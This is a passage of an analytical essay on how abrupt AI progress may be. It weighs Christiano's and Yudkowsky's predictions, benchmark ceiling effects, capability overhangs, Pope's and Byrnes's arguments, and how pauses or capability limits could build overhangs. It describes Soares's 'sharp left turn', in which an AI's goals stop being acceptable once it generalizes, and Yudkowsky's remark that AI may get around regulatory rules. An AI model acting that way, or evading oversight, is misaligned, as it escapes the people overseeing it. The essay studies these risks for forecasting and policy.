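Progress looks more abrupt at individual companies than at the frontier, as Christiano would expect. In a comment of November 2026, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed out that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. It let the company overtake its rivals and lead for a while. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice, so its rate of improvement did not quadruple.

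OpenAI's lead suggests that Yudkowsky was partly right about investment, since one company was ahead on the most productive path and others took time to follow. But the lead was temporary and did not leave everyone else far behind.

There are several explanations for Anthropic's later change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and, according to AP (2026), found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. nostalgebraist suspects that the company was simply getting the benefits of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the data and found that they fit one jump, with the Mythos model family, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. By Anthropic's figures, the first Mythos model was 5.8 points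 above the company's trend, or about five months of progress.

Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The difference matters for the argument from evolution. A late switch to reinforcement learning would be another change of target, whereas AI speeding up AI research would be the feedback loop Yudkowsky has always stressed. That loop can make progress much faster even if developers select for the right thing from the beginning.

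Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates have typically been too high. The large contribution from algorithms makes the question of neglected ideas more important. It also suggests that there have been many useful ideas of moderate size, because progress would have been much more uneven if it had come from a few enormous ones.

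### How a test can exaggerate a jump

Some individual tests seem to show a far more sudden change. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

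A percentage has a floor and a ceiling, however, and this distorts the curve. We can see how by looking at the odds of solving a problem. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1, so the odds grew nearly 800-fold in 14 months. Suppose that they grew at a constant rate, doubling about every six weeks. The score would then have risen like this:

| Months after July 2025 | Score | Gain since the previous row |
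|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 3.5 | 22% | 17 points |
| 7 | 59% | 38 points |
| 10.5 | 89% | 29 points |
| 14 | 98% | 9 points |

The score climbs more than twice as fast in the second period as in the first, and then slows down, although the underlying rate never changes. The floor also hides earlier progress. At the same rate, models would have scored about 0.007% fourteen months before the launch, which would show up as zero on a test with a few dozen problems. Someone looking only at the scores would see scores of zero for years, and then one year in which AI solved almost every problem.

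These few scores can't show that mathematical ability rose steadily, but the improvement was extremely fast either way. Epoch AI's index reduces the distortion by combining tests of different difficulty, so that some are always in the middle of their range. The main change in that index was that it began rising about twice as fast.

A ceiling or floor can matter outside tests too. If a company can't lay off its staff until a system gets 95% of cases right, steady progress may have no effect for years and then a large effect all at once. Christiano would reply that a system that gets 60% right is still worth paying for if a person checks its work.

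### The predictions of 2021 and 2022

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding bets that would distinguish between their views before it was too late to matter. The predictions they did make were mostly about speed and only indirectly about smoothness.

In September 2021, Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Even if it had started at $10 million in mid-2022, it would have reached only a little over $100 million by November 2025. That month, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, the company announced in *Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone* (2025). So Christiano's growth rate was far too low for programming assistants in general, even counting only one of the products on sale.

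Other companies had sold programming assistants for years before Claude Code, so it entered an existing market, as new systems do in Christiano's picture. The episode still looks like a jump because Claude Code had been open to the public for only six months. But it is little evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

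They also disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability that an AI would be able to win gold by the 2025 contest as less than 8%, and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for giving this result at least twice the probability that Christiano did, though he had not called it likely.

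Christiano had written beforehand that such a result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The scores from the years around it give some reason for a smaller increase. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points, one short of gold, although it needed up to three days for some problems. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores that year. The best results from 2024 to 2026 were therefore 28, 35 and 42 points. Gold came much sooner than Christiano expected, but a slightly worse system came before it.

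Shulman and Yudkowsky also disagreed about language models. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4 followed the predicted curves on benchmarks but didn't seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep improving along with the benchmarks, as they had before, and he turned out to be right when GPT-4 was released in 2023.

Shulman would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if he had seen huge kinks in the loss curves for programming or competition mathematics, caused by one discovery and not by more spending. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the obvious candidate, because it began with one company and improved exactly those two abilities. But the trend became only about twice as steep, which is hard to call a huge kink, and companies were spending far more on the method at the same time.

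Pretraining loss would not have shown the sign anyway, since o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this when he told Christiano that the decisive technology might at first bring no big jump on existing tasks, but improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring yet.

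## What does the argument imply about overhangs?

An overhang is unused potential that one further step could release at once. On Christiano's account, apes had one. They already had much of the memory and social understanding that technology requires, but natural selection hardly favoured the remaining skills. Once it began to favour them, the gains came quickly. If he is right, AI should have fewer overhangs of this kind, because developers keep looking for anything that makes their systems more useful.

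Overhangs differ in what lies unused. With an overhang of computing power, the world has far more chips than current programs can use well, so a much better program could spread across them quickly. With an overhang of methods, the missing step is an idea nobody has tried. With an overhang of use, capable systems exist but people do not apply them, perhaps because the law forbids it. Yudkowsky thinks this last kind already exists in much of the economy. In his transcript with Christiano, he says companies can design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it. He concludes that AI may change little until it is clever enough to get around the rules.

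AI Impacts gives the milder example of self-driving cars, which may stay off the roads until they are safe in all circumstances. By then they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, and cycling would suddenly become safer. The group doubts that this happens often, because people can usually use a machine for one skill before they hand over the whole job, as drivers do with navigation. That does not work for every skill. For example, a driver cannot gain a computer's speed this way.

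### Why continuous selection should keep overhangs small

An ability that nobody selects for can stay the same while its prerequisites improve. When somebody selects for it, it can rise quickly to the level those prerequisites allow, as algebra did for Shah's physicist. How far it rises depends on how fast the prerequisites were improving and how long the ability was neglected. Developers who retry an idea every year can miss at most about a year's improvement in its prerequisites.

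AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to hardware. Since human brains are much larger than chimpanzee brains, some people infer that AI developers could get a disproportionately better system just by using more chips. The group replies that if this were so, developers would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time their systems reached any given level of ability, because they would be unlikely to leave such a cheap improvement until the end.

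This reply applies only to methods developers already have. AI Impacts accepts that the opportunity to use more hardware could appear suddenly, for instance if someone discovered a single algorithm behind intelligence. Spare chips are therefore most likely to cause a jump when there is also an overhang of methods.

The group makes a similar argument about copying. Developers probably need more computing power to search for a good design than to train it, and more to train it than to run it, so whoever finds the design could soon run a vast number of copies. But each copy normally replaces a program that was only slightly worse. Copying can enlarge a jump that has some other cause, but the group does not see how copying could start one.

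### Pope's calculation

The best-known argument that AI has no overhang like the human one is a reply to Nate Soares, who predicted a "sharp left turn" in 2022. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the prediction in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Soares expects that some AI will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that whatever had kept its goals acceptable will fail at the same moment. He compares this to humans inventing condoms even though natural selection had shaped them to reproduce.

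Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that the jump in human capabilities had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Evolution adjusts a species' genes once per generation. A brain learns throughout life, but nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Humans preserve some of what they learn by passing it on through culture.

Pope assumes, conservatively in his view, that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, that gives:

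2 × 31.5 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Evolution makes one update per generation. If people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture gains the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, so Pope estimates that it moves roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this view, before culture, a billion times more effort went into learning within lifetimes than into evolution, and the results were lost each generation.

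AI developers are much less wasteful, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run, not into millions of small ones whose results they discard. Each new model starts from scratch, but it also uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so saving their work would gain little. Pope thinks it implausible that AI research has an overhang of anything like a factor of a billion.

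Culture cannot have advanced at his figure of 100,000 times the speed of biological evolution. At that rate it would have matched seven million years of evolution in 70 years, yet some two million years passed between stone flakes and farming. Many of the brain's updates also go toward things that every generation has to learn from scratch, such as walking. At best, his calculation shows how fast culture could eventually become.

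The argument also implies faster cultural progress in other animals than we see. If an ape passed on just one part in a million of what it learned, its culture would advance about 1,200 times as fast as its evolution. Chimpanzees do learn techniques from one another, so something else must have kept their culture from advancing that fast.

### Had other animals already found a way?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection. He doubted that an enormous gain remained from getting around the genetic bottleneck, since evolution had already found so many ways to do it. Many animals pass information to their young without using genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same, which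 Kulveit took to be powerful machinery for imitation.

Pope replied that these channels were already full. They gave each generation a fixed head start but did not let knowledge build up. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation, and parents can teach their young at most 50 units. After 1,000 generations the animals have 1,050 units instead of 1,000, and they are still gaining one per generation. If each generation could instead add 50 units to what it had been taught, the total would be 51,000.

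The reply fits what we know of animals such as homing pigeons, whose routes improve over generations but soon stop improving. It does not explain what removed the limit in humans. Kulveit suggested that some other change, such as the beginning of culture, made it worthwhile to pass on more information, and that people then evolved a greater capacity to do so. In his imaginary example, any ape that repeats a particular 128-bit string becomes 50% fitter. The apes have plenty of capacity to pass the string on, but none has found it yet. When one does, the change is sudden. He also warned against inferring causes from present-day traits. Chihuahuas are very different from wolves, but not because their ancestors had "an overhang of loyalty and harmlessness".

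A commenter answered that without symbolic language, none of the older channels could carry general knowledge about the world. Kulveit thought this helped his case, because language is the sort of invention that might arrive suddenly and make many others possible. If so, Pope could be right about the size of the human overhang, and the step that released it could still have been a discontinuity.

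### Does AI throw its learning away?

Kulveit doubted that AI was free of such waste. Anything new you explained to GPT-4 was lost when you opened a new chat, whereas a person would have remembered it. Reinforcement learning only partly overcomes this, because it works best where a computer can check the answer.

Byrnes argues that knowledge grows when people produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope covers the sharing but says little about the rest. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense even without a computer to check them. In early 2025, Byrnes thought AI could do something similar where a game's rules or a proof checker could show whether an idea worked, but not in strategy, law or philosophy. He expects a future advance to give AI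 this kind of judgment in every field at once.

In 2026, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and the poor results suggest that models still lack some of this judgment. This is a plausible overhang, because better judgment could help models use the large amount they already know. But developers are already selecting for this ability, and the gap remains because the problem is hard. By Christiano's reasoning, partial solutions should come before a full one and sell well.

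### Is the human case still evidence?

Pope concludes that we should not use human evolution to forecast AI at all. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, this amounts to setting p, the chance of a human-like jump without anything general about minds to explain it, close to 1, so the jump is almost no evidence of anything general about minds.

In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the sudden rise of civilization should make people somewhat more worried about a sudden jump in AI, because they would surely have become less worried if civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress to appear. Pope answered that such a slow history is nearly impossible on his understanding of how learning works. Mowshowitz is right that the human jump should increase worry, but Pope's answer limits by how much. If p, the probability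 of the human jump without a general tendency to jump, is 0.99, then the human jump can multiply the odds of such a tendency by at most 1.01. But 0.99 seems far too high, given how much remains unclear about what started human culture.

Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about how fast AI could advance from here. Pope thinks AI could advance very fast by contributing to AI research or by seeking out its own training data, but he doesn't expect either to make progress many orders of magnitude faster than before. Mowshowitz thinks many fast copies of a human-level researcher would speed it up that much. He adds that even if AI took over the research one role at a time, a transition lasting a few years would be very abrupt compared with the centuries of industrial civilization. Pope replies that a fast takeoff would be a sharp left turn only if earlier safety measures also failed.

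### When an idea waits for more computing power

Pope compares AI's overhang with evolution's, but an overhang far smaller than a billionfold could still matter. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo points out that computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea. The effect of that growth on the eventual jump in capabilities depends on how ideas and computing power combine.

Suppose that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and that, without the idea, a system's usefulness equals its computing power. If developers neglect the idea for four years, they then have 2.5⁴, or about 39, times as much computing power to use with it. The last column below measures the jump as AI Impacts does, in years of earlier progress.

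| What the idea does | If developers use it at once | After four years of neglect | Size of the later jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to usefulness | 1 becomes 3 | 39 becomes 41 | about three weeks |
| Triples usefulness | 1 becomes 3 | 39 becomes 117 | 1.2 years |
| Makes usefulness grow as computing power to the power 1.5 | no change | 39 becomes 244 | 2 years |

If the idea only adds to what computing power does, growth in computing power soon makes it irrelevant. If it multiplies the effect, the absolute gain after four years is 39 times as large, at 78 points instead of 2, but it still equals 1.2 years of progress, as it would have at the start. People may notice the absolute gain more, since tripling the ability of a very strong system could change far more than tripling that of a weak one.

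Neglect makes the discontinuity larger only when the idea works better at larger scale, as in the last row. There, each year of neglect adds half a year to the discontinuity, so it would take 20 years of neglect to produce a ten-year discontinuity, which AI Impacts found to be rare. It would take less time if the idea depended more strongly on scale.

Ngo was very uncertain which case applies. His best guess was that in the past, ideas replaced computing power, because programmers wrote their own knowledge of a field into their programs, and that ideas now increasingly help make use of computing power. He therefore distrusted comparisons with technology in general and preferred to look at fields that depend on something rapidly becoming cheaper, such as DNA sequencing.

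### Byrnes and the undiscovered method

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes an extreme overhang of methods. He believes that language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers add to them, and that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain does, eventually will. His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, which he describes as roughly 100 million repetitions of one basic unit. Nobody knows how it works, but humans invented farming, computers and rockets all with the same brain design.

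He guesses that a human-level system of this kind would need about one consumer graphics chip, even for training. Once the method does anything impressive, he expects researchers to need between 0 and 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, which would take two years at most and perhaps almost no time. The AI would not need to improve itself. He also expects the world to already have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of such systems. Whenever researchers got stuck, they could look for tricks in 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

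The obvious reply, which Byrnes associated with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes conceded that profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years, but gave wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also argued that a problem can stay open for a very long time even if its solution turns out to be simple, and mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Today's AI might help find the new method, but Byrnes expected language models to be no more than a useful tool in the search, and said he was not sure it mattered if he was wrong.

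He says the neglect arises because a new method will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do something that language models cannot, and language models can do a lot. This reverses Christiano's argument, because selecting for usefulness favours whatever is most useful now. It can deny support to a method whose early versions are worse than the existing product, much as natural selection removed the first steps towards accurate copying. As language models improve, a new method has to do more before anybody wants it. Investors, unlike natural selection, can pay for a method that is not useful yet, though they have to guess which one deserves the money. Byrnes says that people have spent billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns.

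Critics in the comments accepted that a new method might exist but not that it would arrive so suddenly. One argued that researchers would first have an inefficient version, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain, and would run it on huge clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. They might also combine it with language models, which would make the change even more gradual. A simple core also doesn't imply quick progress. The same critic thought a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet those models took many years to develop.

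Byrnes replies that smooth progress requires some ingredient that is slow to improve, and he cannot see what it would be. The critic answers that it is efficiency. Judging by DeepMind's Go programs, ten times the computing power improves play by roughly two to four standard deviations of human skill. The critic therefore estimates that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best takes 30 to 300 times the computing power. For AI in general, the critic expects smaller gains of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. The same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would then take nearly 40,000 times the computing power, unless better algorithms reduced the amount needed.

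Another commenter argued that natural selection built the brain in small steps, each of which had to help its owner, so the brain's method should consist of many separately useful parts. Researchers who found some of them should then get a weaker but working system. The reply was that people who copy a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though engineers developed the original through a series of cruder machines. Copying the brain could therefore be more sudden than evolving it. Byrnes adds that partial versions would be unimpressive next to language models, so few people would notice them.

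None of this shows that the neglected method exists or needs as little computing power as Byrnes thinks, and he acknowledges that his essay does not defend his figure. According to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he still expected a qualitatively different kind of AI after coding assistants had become much better. The progress of language models in 2026 does not refute him, but it leaves fewer tasks on which a new method could show a sudden advantage.

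### When does a pause build an overhang?

People who want to slow AI down have to consider overhangs too, because a pause is a deliberate form of neglect. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day became willing. Suppose AI could double the pace of research this year, quadruple it next year and make it eight times as fast the year after. The pace doubles each year if people use AI throughout, but if they forbid it for three years while the models keep improving, the pace rises eightfold on the day they lift the ban. In practice the rise would be somewhat smaller, because the models would have improved more slowly without AI's help.

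In general, a pause builds an overhang when it stops one ingredient of progress and lets the others continue. If governments banned large training runs for four years but companies kept buying chips, the first run after the ban could use 39 times as much computing power, at the growth rate in the earlier example. If researchers also kept publishing new methods, the jump would be larger. A pause that stopped chips, methods and use together would add nothing to the overhang, because developers would resume where they had left off. Such a pause would also be much harder to enforce.

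How a pause ends also matters. Suppose development halts for N years while the potential for better systems keeps growing at its old pace. If developers are then limited to k times that pace, they need N/(k − 1) years to catch up. After a two-year halt, this takes two years if the limit is twice the old pace and four years if it is 1.5 times. Without a limit, they could catch up almost at once.

Proposals made in 2026 to limit how fast capabilities grow fit this picture better than a complete halt does. An overhang can still build up if the limit applies only to the systems companies release. Anthropic estimated that its models were gaining about 13.6 points a year on a general index of capability. If a rule let released models gain only 7 points a year while unreleased ones kept gaining 13.6, the gap after three years would be about 20 points, or a year and a half of progress at the faster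 rate. That is twice the lead that OpenAI's o1 opened up in 2024. If the limit also covered what companies train and use internally, the overhang would be much smaller, although chips and untested ideas could still accumulate. Companies would have less reason to stockpile either if they expected the limit to last.

How well such limits work also depends on what regulators measure. Kaplan reports that better algorithms have recently contributed more to the growth than computing power has, so a limit on computing power would miss much of it. A limit on test scores would hold back the abilities tested, but others could keep improving unnoticed. Byrnes tells a story about a designer called Ev, who creates humans, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and returns to find them doing things she never expected. *A lens on the sharp left turn* calls her absence "slack" and suggests that the danger lies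 in loose supervision of a learning process. If regulators test often for new abilities and don't rely on a fixed list, a gap has less time to grow unnoticed.

Byrnes is pessimistic about slowing AI down. He thinks the important work is in small experiments that researchers publish freely, and that campaigns against language models may even help people who want to replace those models, because they can present their own work as safer. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known, so monitoring large data centres would achieve little. One group could still go slowly if it had a long lead and kept its algorithms secret, but he expects this to gain months at best. If his critics are right that the first versions will need enormous clusters, governments that control those clusters could slow the new method too, perhaps for a year or more,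 until it runs on cheap hardware.

Even a pause that builds an overhang can be worthwhile. If developers catch up completely afterwards, the most powerful systems arrive no earlier than they would have without the pause, and researchers get extra time to work on safety first. But they have less time with systems slightly weaker than the most powerful ones. How serious that is depends on whether they can learn what they need from the models they already have.
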